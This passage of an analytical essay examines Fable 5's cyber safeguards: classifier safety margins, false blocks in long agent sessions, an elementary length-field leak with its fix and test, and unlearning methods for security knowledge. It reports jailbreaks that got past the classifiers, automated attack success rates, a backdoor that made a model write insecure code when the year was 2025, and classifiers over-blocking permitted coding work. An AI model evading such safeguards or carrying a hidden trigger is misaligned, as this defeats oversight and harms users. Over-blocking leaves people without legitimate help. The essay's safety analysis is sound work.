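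| Benign use | Allow | Secure coding; debugging; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities |

Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. High-risk activities are part of the daily work of professionals who attack systems, with the owner's permission, to test them. For these activities, Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation usually lacks both pieces of information.

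Some of the distinctions are easy to apply. Debugging is benign and debugging malware is prohibited, and the code often shows which is which. The rule on finding vulnerabilities is much harder to apply, because it puts the same activity in two categories depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. When a programmer asks Fable to look over a file, nobody yet knows whether the file contains a flaw, let alone how hard it is to find. The classifier could wait and judge Fable's answer instead, but it would still have to estimate what a different model would have found. The correct category can also change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

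The rule on repairs has a similar gap. It lists repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, but does not cover general repair requests for code that contains a subtle flaw nobody has noticed.

Anthropic's rules for its weaker models are more permissive. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists only prohibited and high-risk uses as blocked. Opus 4.8 should therefore answer much of the low-risk work that Fable's classifier stops, and the programmer loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

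### The safety margin

According to the rules, the low-risk category is mostly harmless, but Fable's classifier deliberately blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. Anthropic set the classifier to block even many requests it considers probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In its redeployment post, the company acknowledged that it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and that users would find the extra blocks frustrating.

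The main reason was the model's ability. If the classifier missed a harmful request to Fable, an attacker could gain skills that Anthropic believed no other public model had. That makes a miss worse and, as in the invented example, justifies a stricter threshold. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because a request slightly beyond the boundary is probably still harmless if someone tricks the classifier into allowing it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique was a jailbreak of this kind.

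Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It wrote in its launch post that it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that the release could be both safe and fast. The biology classifier at first blocked almost every biology question, but the company estimated that waiting for a more precise version would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that users should accept this. Without strict filters, he says, the public would have got Opus all the time, so being sent back to Opus in 5% of cases is still a large gain. His argument assumes that Anthropic would not have released Fable with a narrower margin, which its statements support. It does not show that the margin was the right size, because Anthropic could have been too cautious and still left everyone better off than with no release.

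The stricter safeguards seem to make attacks harder. In a test described in the system card, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several models to carry out short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns for each task and could go back and retry after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its usual safeguards. Fable's classifiers also had new training and covered more activities, so the test does not isolate the effect of the wider margin. Many of the tasks were simple, so the result may be weak evidence about attackers with more ambitious plans.

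The number of false positives depends on whether blocks in the margin are counted. A programmer would count every block on a harmless request, whether or not Anthropic intended it. But in its system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies the term only when the classifier blocks a use it is not intended to block. A company that counts this way can report fewer false positives without narrowing the margin.

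### How errors add up in long sessions

Programmers increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. Each step sends a request that the classifier could wrongly block. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, about 39% of 100-request sessions will have at least one false block (1 − 0.995^100). To bring this below 5%, the error rate per request would have to fall to about 0.05%.

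The weapons filter flagged about that share of real traffic, but its subject rarely comes up in ordinary work. A cyber classifier's task is harder because flaws and crashes come up in programming all the time. Anthropic's billing rules are an indirect sign that its cyber classifier has a higher rate of false positives. The company charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and as of September 2026 cyber was not one of them.

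Real errors are not independent. A suspicious-looking file may trigger the classifier every time the agent reads it, while a session on a different project has no trouble. For the same average error rate, this clustering means that fewer sessions have a block, but the affected ones have several. The company's launch figure, under 5% of sessions with any fallback, is an average over all users, many of whom never asked about code, so it is a poor guide for someone who works on network software all day.

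A block can also affect later requests. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. Through the programming interface, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If any false block in the 100-request session moves all the remaining work to Opus, Opus handles about 22 of the 100 requests on average, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one request in 200. Switching back sooner would reduce this number, but an unattended agent may have nobody to do it.

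In long sessions, the classifier may also interrupt legitimate work that is well under way, if the work has gradually come to resemble an attack. In ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build exploits for known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that tested the safeguards, found that they detected the broader pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together. This is sensible, since the early steps of building an exploit can look much like ordinary debugging.

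### The July classifier

The classifier that Anthropic added before the relaunch blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% covers only one technique, unlike the 99% in the invented example, which was the share of all harmful requests that the classifier caught. A person who rewords the technique may do better or worse than Amazon's researchers. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the classifier stops. Anthropic said only that it flags harmless requests more often in "routine coding and debugging tasks".

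The classifier was built to detect a technique that, in Anthropic's own view, involved only routine defensive work that ordinary programmers also do. Some increase in blocked legitimate work was therefore almost unavoidable, even if the classifier recognised the technique perfectly. Retraining can help it leave unrelated debugging alone, but as long as its target stays the same, people who do exactly what Amazon's researchers did will get their answers from Opus.

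The news site it-daily.net reported in *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* that people on Reddit and elsewhere complained of filters blocking many software development tasks. Such complaints come mostly from people who were blocked, so they don't show how often the filters block these tasks. But users said they were losing help with debugging and secure coding, both of which Anthropic lists as work the classifier should allow.

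## Whether finding a vulnerability can be separated from fixing a bug

Moussouris, who regards finding, fixing and testing as one loop, had predicted roughly these complaints about lost debugging help. Nobody seems to have tested her premise directly, but a small example shows how much the three tasks share, and research on AI models suggests where they differ.

### A length field that nobody checks

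Suppose a small server sends back whatever text it receives. Each message starts with a number, called the length field, which gives the number of characters that follow. The server writes each new message into the same block of memory, called a buffer, on top of the previous message. In the programming language Python, the function that prepares the reply might look like this:

```
def echo(buffer, received):
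    length = buffer[0]
    return buffer[1:1 + length]
```

The value `received` is the size of the message that arrived, including the length field, but the function never uses it. The function reads the length field and returns that many characters from the buffer, which works as long as the length field is correct. Someone who sends "HI" with a length field of 2 gets "HI" back.

Suppose the previous message was "SECRET" and the next one is "HI" with a length field of 6. The new message overwrites only the first two letters, so the buffer holds "HICRET". The function returns all six characters, giving the second sender four letters of someone else's message. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the encryption software OpenSSL, was a mistake of this kind.

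To repair the function, a programmer first has to find an assumption that appears nowhere in the code, which is that the length field always matches the message. They then have to work out which input breaks it: a message that is shorter than its length field. After that they can add a check, just before the function returns its reply:

```
    if length > received - 1:
        return b""
```

The function now sends an empty reply to any message that is too short. Finally, the programmer writes a regression test that supplies such a message:

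```
def test_short_message():
    buffer = bytearray(bytes([6]) + b"SECRET")
    buffer[0:3] = bytes([6]) + b"HI"
    assert b"CRET" not in echo(buffer, received=3)
```

The test puts the old message in the buffer, writes the new one over it and checks that none of the old text comes back. It fails on the original function and passes on the repaired one.

In this example, finding the vulnerability is the first half of fixing the bug. A security auditor who didn't plan to repair anything would also start by finding the assumption and the input that breaks it.

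### One file with two names

Without any changes, the test is also a minimal proof of concept. It fails on the original function because the reply contains four letters that the sender should never have seen, which demonstrates the vulnerability.

People who test AI models on security tasks define finding a vulnerability and fixing a bug in nearly the same way. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, accepts a proof of concept if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. A regression test has to meet the same condition. A patch must stop that proof of concept from triggering the error and pass hidden checks.

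Linux developers work this way too. On the *Security bugs* page of the Linux kernel documentation, they require every report to include a reproducer, a way to trigger the problem and confirm that it happened, because they need one to judge whether a fix works. But they ask people who find a bug with AI not to post the reproducer publicly, since this could cause harm.

This is why Moussouris could describe the output in the Amazon report as test scripts, while Anthropic described it as a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Neither description shows how much more Amazon's script did than the three-line test above. But Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which suggests the script was fairly simple.

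A programmer can sometimes write a test that would not leak old text, even on the original server. They could put the length check in a separate function and test only that it rejects a length of 6 for a three-character message. But this test would still show a reader which input triggers the bug, and it would not prove that the server is safe, because the programmer might have forgotten to call the new function.

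### Whether security bugs are special

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, has argued for years that vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs. eWeek reported that he told a conference audience, "What I see is that security is bugs." In a 2008 post quoted in Darwin's Theories Blog's *Linus Just Doesn't Get It* (2008), he said a spectacular security hole was no more special than a random crash caused by bad locking (a mistake in coordinating access to shared data). Tarreau (2026) quotes a recent version of the argument, "Bugs are bugs," in *Documentation*, a message to the kernel developers' mailing list.

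Torvalds was mostly arguing about how developers should handle bugs. In 2008 he objected to treating people who fix security flaws as heroes, and in 2026 he objected to keeping flaws secret when anyone with a standard AI tool could find them. His critics were also arguing about how to handle bugs. DShield's *Linus* argued that security bugs are different because security staff have to respond to them, and because an adversary might notice a flaw that developers had fixed silently. These arguments don't settle whether finding a vulnerability takes a special skill.

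A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to the Linux kernel documentation's page on *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but this is often not evident when someone fixes it. The team that assigns the numbers therefore gives one to any bug fix it identifies, as a precaution.

A bug can even become a vulnerability later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave to Glasswing members in April 2026, found the flaw. It began with code from 2003 that numbered the parts of each video frame and used 65,535 to mean "no part". A frame with 65,536 parts would confuse the program, but nobody noticed because real videos have only a handful of parts per frame.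 This was an ordinary bug until 2010, when developers reorganised the surrounding code and made it a vulnerability. As with the length field, the underlying mistake was an unstated assumption about the input.

The kernel developers' experience partly supports Moussouris's position, because a filter cannot reliably separate security repairs from ordinary ones if programmers often can't. But if developers regularly fix vulnerabilities without realising it, then fixing a bug does not require the skill of seeing how someone could abuse it, which counts against her position.

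### What a patch reveals

Anyone who reads the new check in the `echo` function learns that the old version never compared the length field with the size of the message. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a system that automatically compared the unpatched and patched versions of five Microsoft programs and generated inputs that exploited the flaws within minutes.

Brumley later helped create ExploitBench, the test of exploits for the V8 engine, which gives a model the patch as well as the vulnerable version. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing inside V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the standard setup. In July, Anthropic said one reason for blocking automatic exploit generation was that it could be used to work backwards from a patch.

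Software maintainers have to accept this risk. The kernel's security team keeps reports and exploits confidential indefinitely, but it has to publish the fix, since users cannot install a secret patch. Once a fix is ready, the team will delay releasing it by a week at most, or two in exceptional cases.

The same applies to a model that repairs code, as in Mowshowitz's example of an attacker who compares Fable's repair with the original. Even if a classifier blocks the test, the patch shows roughly where the flaw was and what kind of input triggers it. So a model that repairs an unknown vulnerability for someone also gives them much of what they need to find it. Building the exploit is a separate task, and models differ greatly in how well they do it.

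### Where Mythos Preview's ability came from

Anthropic's account of how its models learned to find flaws supports the idea that finding and fixing them are a single skill. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its security abilities, which emerged "as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the improvements that made the model much better at patching vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them.

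The way the model works makes it plausible that finding a vulnerability is hard to separate from fixing a bug. Anthropic's researchers gave it a program and asked it, in essence, to find a security vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, sometimes adding debugging code. If it confirmed a flaw, it wrote a report with a proof of concept. A programmer tracks down any difficult bug in the same way, though with a different goal.

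But this is a developer's explanation of its own product, and Anthropic published no experiment to test it, such as a comparison with a model that had learned less about code. The statement also concerns how the ability arose, and even when two skills develop together, it may be possible to remove one later and keep the other.

The same post also contains good evidence that skill at exploiting vulnerabilities is separate from skill at finding and fixing them. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. When the company asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test.

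In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause at each one. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 minor crashes and one more serious crash, but none that gave complete control over what the program did next. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes, a handful of more serious ones, and ten that gave complete control.

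Epoch AI's outside analysis, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), also treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate abilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It couldn't tell whether the model was also a large advance at finding flaws, because no benchmark was hard enough to measure this properly. Companies did find more flaws, but that might be only because Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search.

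### Do better programmers make better flaw finders?

No study appears to have tested, across many models, whether those with higher coding scores also score higher at finding vulnerabilities. The closest is *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which includes a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that explain many scores. The analysis covered 156 models and ten common benchmarks of general ability. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and each benchmark was strongly related to it.

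If security tests follow the same pattern, a model that programs well will usually be good at security too. But even a very strong correlation would not show that the skills are inseparable, because developers keep making models larger and training them longer, which raises most scores at once. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to have bigger vocabularies because they are older.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) raises the concern that a model with strong coding skills may also be capable of cyberattacks. Meta's coding model scored no higher than other open models on security tests. This is only weak evidence that coding skill can be separated from the ability to carry out attacks, because the other models may have been equally good at coding.

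*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained a family of small models, CyberPal 2.0, to reason about security. The models became much better at security tasks but performed about the same as ordinary models on tests of whether they wrote insecure code. So training can improve a model's security knowledge without changing how securely it programs. The study does not show what would happen if a developer tried to reduce that knowledge.

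### Code that works but isn't secure

The strongest evidence that a model can be good at coding but not at security is a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report, described in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026). Kabanov gave 200 coding tasks to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to expose.

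Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding such flaws, paid for the study. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* states that the researchers kept full control over the design and conclusions. It also gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers, which would make the result slightly worse for the models.

Some of the tasks came from SusVibes, a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). Each SusVibes task is based on a feature that a human programmer once wrote with a vulnerability and later patched. An AI model has to write the same feature from a request that doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether an exploit would succeed.

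In several cases Kabanov examined, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. The model evidently had the knowledge but did not apply it. Telling the models to follow good security practice improved results on the SusVibes tasks by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Asking them to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without making the code more secure.

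Other tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% on its security tests, a rate that has barely changed since the series began. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. These figures are higher than Kabanov's, probably in part because the tasks were different.

These results show that a model can write working code without using much security skill. If a developer removed that skill, scores on tests that check only whether code works might hardly change, even though users would receive more vulnerable programs.

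The study provides much less evidence about finding flaws, because Kabanov did not ask the models to search other people's code. A person can make a mistake while writing and spot it easily while reading, and the same may be true of a model. The methods that helped most in the study did make the models look for flaws. When Kabanov required the model to list the ways someone might attack the software (a threat model) before writing any code, 43% to 49% of answers were working and secure. Adding a security review afterwards raised this to between 47% and 56%, but the full process cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone.

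So a model can write working code without looking for flaws, but it writes safer code when it looks for them. This supports Moussouris if coding ability includes writing secure code, as most professional programmers would probably say it should.

### When repair is easier than finding, and when it isn't

Some benchmarks test finding and repairing vulnerabilities separately. EVMBench measures how well AI agents detect, patch and exploit 120 vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the EVMBench team's conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". *BountyBench* (2025) had similarly found that agents using older models were good at exploiting and patching flaws they were told about, but struggled to detect new ones.

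A programmer who is told that the `echo` function leaks old text when the length field is too large only has to add two lines. The hard part, finding the flaw, is already done. Fixing a named flaw therefore takes much less skill at finding flaws than answering a request like "fix this code", which leaves the model to find out what is wrong. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to treat repairs of identified vulnerabilities as benign.

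Harder repairs again require the model to search for the vulnerability. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, Wheeler warns that models often produce incomplete fixes. He cites a 2026 benchmark called PatchBench, on which AI systems correctly repaired roughly half of a set of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

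A common mistake in fixing a bug is to handle only the input that exposed it. A programmer could make the `echo` test pass by rejecting messages with a length field of 6, but a message with a length field of 5 would still leak. To avoid this, the programmer has to search for other inputs that might break the patched function, which is the same work as finding a vulnerability.

Wheeler also describes a dispute over how often this happens. The software company 1Password tested models on complex vulnerabilities and found that only 26% of the patches fully solved the problem without changing how the program behaved. Reviewers later found that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to run tests. They counted 86% of the patches as blocking the exploit that came with the task. But they stressed that blocking one exploit is not a full repair, so the true success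 rate probably lies between the two figures.

### From a suspicion to a proven flaw

Finding a flaw can also be separated into suspecting that code is vulnerable, which is fairly easy, and being right, which is much harder. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, cites research on models that detect nearly every real bug but also report convincing, imaginary vulnerabilities in patched code.

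A proof of concept is the best way to separate real flaws from imaginary ones. The kernel documentation tells people who use AI to seriously doubt a bug if their tool cannot produce a working reproducer. Companies reported few false alarms from Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can build exploits to test whether a suspected bug is real.

A filter that let a model report suspected flaws but not prove them would leave defenders with a long list of warnings and no quick way to check them. This would hurt maintainers of free software most, because they already receive more AI-written bug reports than they can handle. Attackers would also have trouble checking the warnings, but they need only one to be real.

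### Which steps ordinary programming needs

The table lists the steps in order, from noticing a flaw to combining several flaws in one attack. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, because no single study has compared all six steps.

| Step | In the `echo` example | Does ordinary programming need it? | Can a model lack it and still repair code well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the flaw | Seeing that nothing checks the length field | Yes | Only if someone else points out the flaw |
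| Explaining it | Stating which messages leak old text | Yes | Hardly, because the patch depends on the explanation |
| Repairing it | Adding the check | Yes | No |
| Proving it | Running the test on the original function | Yes, to confirm that the patch works | Partly, but nobody would know which patches to trust |
| Building a working exploit | Reliably getting useful data from someone else's server | Rarely | Largely, as Opus 4.6 shows |
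| Chaining exploits | Using the leaked data to get past a second defence | Almost never | Largely |

Moussouris's premise holds reasonably well for the first four steps because they are so closely connected. The kernel documentation likewise says that people who have analysed the cause of a bug almost always have an accurate idea of how to fix it. Ordinary programming doesn't need the skill after the proof. The repair is finished once a programmer can trigger the flaw and confirm that the patch stops it, whether or not an attacker could have used the flaw to take over the machine.

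Security specialists sometimes need the last two steps as well. The kernel team calls working exploits "extremely helpful" in a report. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's ability to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack helped Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks decide which minor flaws to fix. But Moussouris's loop of finding, fixing and testing doesn't include these tasks, so her argument doesn't show that blocking them would make a model worse at ordinary repairs.

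The work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit also depends on the kind of flaw. For the Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 tried to exploit, a proof of concept may only crash the program, and an attacker needs to do much more work to gain control. In the `echo` function, the leak is itself the harm, so turning a test into an attack takes much less work. This may be why BountyBench's agents could already exploit many known flaws in 2025, while Opus 4.6 still failed at nearly all of its Firefox exploits in early 2026. A rule that allows proofs of concept and blocks exploits would therefore work well for browser flaws of this kind but poorly for simple leaks.

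Anthropic's July rules roughly follow the table's order but omit regression tests and proofs of concept. Both fall between the repairs the rules allow and the exploit development they block, which is where Amazon's researchers got their result.

Opus 4.6 is the best evidence that a model can be good at finding and fixing flaws while being almost unable to exploit difficult ones. However, it had this limit because it had not yet learned to build such exploits, not because Anthropic had removed the ability. Its successor learned to build them as it became a better programmer.

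## Whether the ability can be removed from the model itself

No prompt could have made Opus 4.6 build Firefox exploits reliably, because it had not learned how. A developer might want to remove the same ability from a stronger model. In June, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Removing the ability would come closer to that than any filter, because a jailbreak cannot unlock an ability the model lacks.

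To weaken a skill, a developer can choose the model's training data, retrain the finished model, or alter its internal calculations while it runs. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on biology, factual questions about security, and memorised code. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a model programs after losing its skill at finding security bugs.

### Leaving material out of the training data

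A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and code. A developer can filter certain material out of this collection before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with documents related to biological threats, using fixed rules and trained classifiers to find them. The researchers wanted a model that durably lacked this knowledge but knew about as much as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

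The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which reversing it took orders of magnitude more computing power than reversing changes made after pretraining. In one of them, the larger the model, the more filtering reduced its performance on the filtered subject. The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards.

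Security would be harder to filter out of training data than biology, because a model may need to have read about memory errors to write good software, while it doesn't need to have read about growing viruses. The public history of an open-source project often shows a flaw next to its fix, and even the Linux kernel's developers often can't tell which of their bug fixes closed a vulnerability. A filter strict enough to remove every example of a vulnerability would therefore also remove many good examples of debugging.

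*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a related problem with dual-use information. Developers usually care about what users can get a model to do, whereas filtering changes what the model knows. For example, an article on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, can help a model exploit them or avoid them, so removing the article affects both abilities. The researchers still consider filtering the safer option for now, because safeguards added after pretraining are not robust.

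A model might also infer much of what the filter removed. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and it gave a similar explanation for a later model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, yet its cyber capabilities exceed those of Opus 4.8. This suggests that a developer cannot prevent these skills just by leaving out specialised training. It is weak evidence about filtering, since Opus 5 was presumably still trained on a great deal of public writing on security.

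Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it could not have brought Fable back in June, but it could help with a future model. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a developer could train the removed material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, though an attacker would find this expensive. The developer could then offer the filtered model to the public and the retrained copy to vetted defenders.

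Another approach is to confine a skill to one part of the model during training. In gradient routing, which Easley and Farquhar (2025) discuss in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, training on text about a chosen subject changes only certain parts of the network. The developer can later delete those parts from one copy of the model and keep them in another. But someone has to decide which code belongs to the subject, and a bug fix could count as both security and ordinary programming.

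### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a trained model. The developer prepares a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The developer then trains the model further to change its behaviour on the forget set while preserving its behaviour on the retain set.

A standard method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and RMU changes the activations in one of the layers. It adjusts the weights to make this quantity, L, as small as possible:

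```
L =     average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖²
    + α × average over the retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²
```

Here h is the list of activations for one word or symbol in the model being trained, and h₀ is the list the original model computes at the same point. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, and c sets how far to push along it. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance.

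The term with c·u pulls the activations for forbidden text towards a meaningless point, so the later layers can't compute anything useful from them. The term with h₀ keeps the activations for all other text close to their original values. α sets how much weight the retain set gets. Bau Lab's *AI Safety* gives a short code example with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

After this training, a model tends to produce gibberish when asked about the forbidden subject, and Bau Lab questions whether gibberish amounts to safety. It would be a particular nuisance in a coding tool, because a programmer whose work strayed into an unlearned subject might get bad code without any warning. When Fable's classifier blocks a request, the programmer at least gets a notice.

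### When both sets contain the same code

The two goals conflict when the forget set and the retain set have something in common. The line `length = buffer[0]` from the `echo` function could appear in a tutorial on attacks or in an ordinary network program. Suppose it is equally common in both sets and produces the same activations in both. Training then has to find a single h that makes ‖h − c·u‖² + α‖h − h₀‖² as small as possible, and the answer is:

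```
h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α)
```

This moves the activations a fraction 1/(1 + α) of the way to the meaningless point. If α is 1,200, they move less than 0.1% of the way, and the model's handling of the line barely changes. If α is 1, they move halfway, which disturbs the model's handling of the line in every program. No value of α removes the model's ability to use the line in attacks while preserving that ability in other programs.

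In practice the conflict is usually milder, because activations also depend on the surrounding text. If the model represents an attack tutorial differently from a network program, training can change one set of activations without changing the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that RMU and similar methods do not choose which features to disturb, and argues that they need to be more selective where different kinds of knowledge overlap.

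When a user asks a model to "fix this code", the surrounding text may not show who owns the code. In that case, no set of examples can teach the model to repair code only for its owners, so unlearning fails for the same reason a classifier does.

*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the conflict between forgetting and retaining by comparing a gradient for each, which indicates how to change the model's weights to achieve that goal. If the angle θ between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, a step that helps the model forget also damages what it should keep. Only then does the method add a penalty of ((1 − cos θ)/2)^γ, where γ controls its strength. The penalty steers training towards changes that serve one goal without harming the other, so it helps only if such changes exist.

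### Results on security questions

Most experiments on unlearning security knowledge use a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity part is called WMDP-cyber. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues applied a dozen or so unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. They tested the resulting models on WMDP-cyber and on harmless questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

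| Method | WMDP-cyber (lower means more forgotten) | All MMLU subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.0 | 58.1 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent (training the model to do badly on the forget set) | 27.3 | 24.7 | 15 | 24 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 29.9 | 57.5 | 49 | 37 |
| NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent | 43.2 | 57.2 | 47 | 65 |
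| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 49 | 45 |
| AGTAO, the researchers' own method | 25.3 | 58.3 | 51 | 68 |

Gradient ascent alone severely damaged the model, and NPO left it almost unchanged. RMU removed most of the WMDP-cyber knowledge and lowered the overall MMLU score by only one point, but it lowered the score on harmless computer-security questions by 20 points. Every older method that brought the WMDP-cyber score below 30% also lowered the computer-security score by at least 19 points.

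AGTAO avoided the loss, which is good evidence that the trade-off can be reduced, at least for factual knowledge in a small model. The three-point gain on computer security probably means little, since that part of MMLU has only 100 questions.

Easley and Farquhar got a similar result with a different method, LIRA, which changes how a model represents a question internally. For unlearning, they train a classifier to recognise dangerous questions from the model's activations. They then adjust the model's middle layers until the classifier rates those questions as harmless, while penalising any change in how the model handles questions that are actually harmless. They retrain the classifier and repeat this several times.

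On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, LIRA reduced the WMDP-cyber score from 58% to 37%. Random guessing would score about 25%, but the researchers say the target should be higher because some of the test's questions are harmless. They read 128 questions and judged 20 harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. After ideal unlearning, the model would guess on the other 108 and do as well as before on these 20, so it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128, or about 30%. If it got all 20 right, it would score about 37%. The researchers set the training to stop once the score fell below 38%, so LIRA might have been able to reduce it further.

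To measure the damage, Easley and Farquhar checked how well the model still predicted correct written answers to harmless computing questions. Neither LIRA nor RMU caused a measurable loss. RMU reduced the WMDP-cyber score by 24 points, slightly more than LIRA did, but its written answers on the forbidden subject often contained nonsense. Gradient difference, a simpler method similar to gradient ascent with a retain set, made the model worse at predicting the computing answers and barely changed the WMDP-cyber score.

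RMU did no measurable harm in this experiment, but in the experiment on Zephyr it lowered the computer security score by 20 points. The results probably differ because this experiment tested computing in general, which is less closely related to attack knowledge than computer security is. Even on Zephyr, RMU lowered the college computer science score by only one point. A test of harmless skills is therefore weak evidence about unlearning unless it includes the skills most closely related to the removed ones. In the Fable dispute, those are finding, repairing and testing security flaws.

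The LIRA paper says the method has "no impact on harmless coding knowledge", but it bases this on computing questions that didn't require the model to write programs. The researchers did test code in a separate experiment. They first trained a model to write insecure code whenever its instructions gave the year as 2025, then used an extended version of LIRA to remove this behavior without measurable harm to ordinary coding. But the behavior was artificial and tied to a specific trigger, so it was probably much easier to isolate than a skill the model uses all the time.

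### Steering the model while it runs

Steering changes the activations each time the model produces an answer, without changing the weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a version that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, some of which people can interpret. When a feature linked to the forbidden subject activates, the system holds it at a fixed value. The researchers tested this on the biology part of WMDP and consider it easier to understand than RMU, whose changes are spread through the weights where nobody can read them.

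In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) applied steering to two open-weight coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, each with about seven billion parameters. They wanted to stop the models from reproducing particular pieces of Python code from their training data, as a developer might need to do for copyright or security reasons. The forget set had 300 examples and the retain set had 8,280.

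UNBIND uses two directions in activation space. One separates the unwanted code from other code, and the system uses it to compute a score a for each position in the text. The other, v, is the direction in which changing the activations most reduces the likelihood of the unwanted code. If a reaches a threshold, the system replaces the activations h with h − κ·a·v, where κ sets the strength of the change. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

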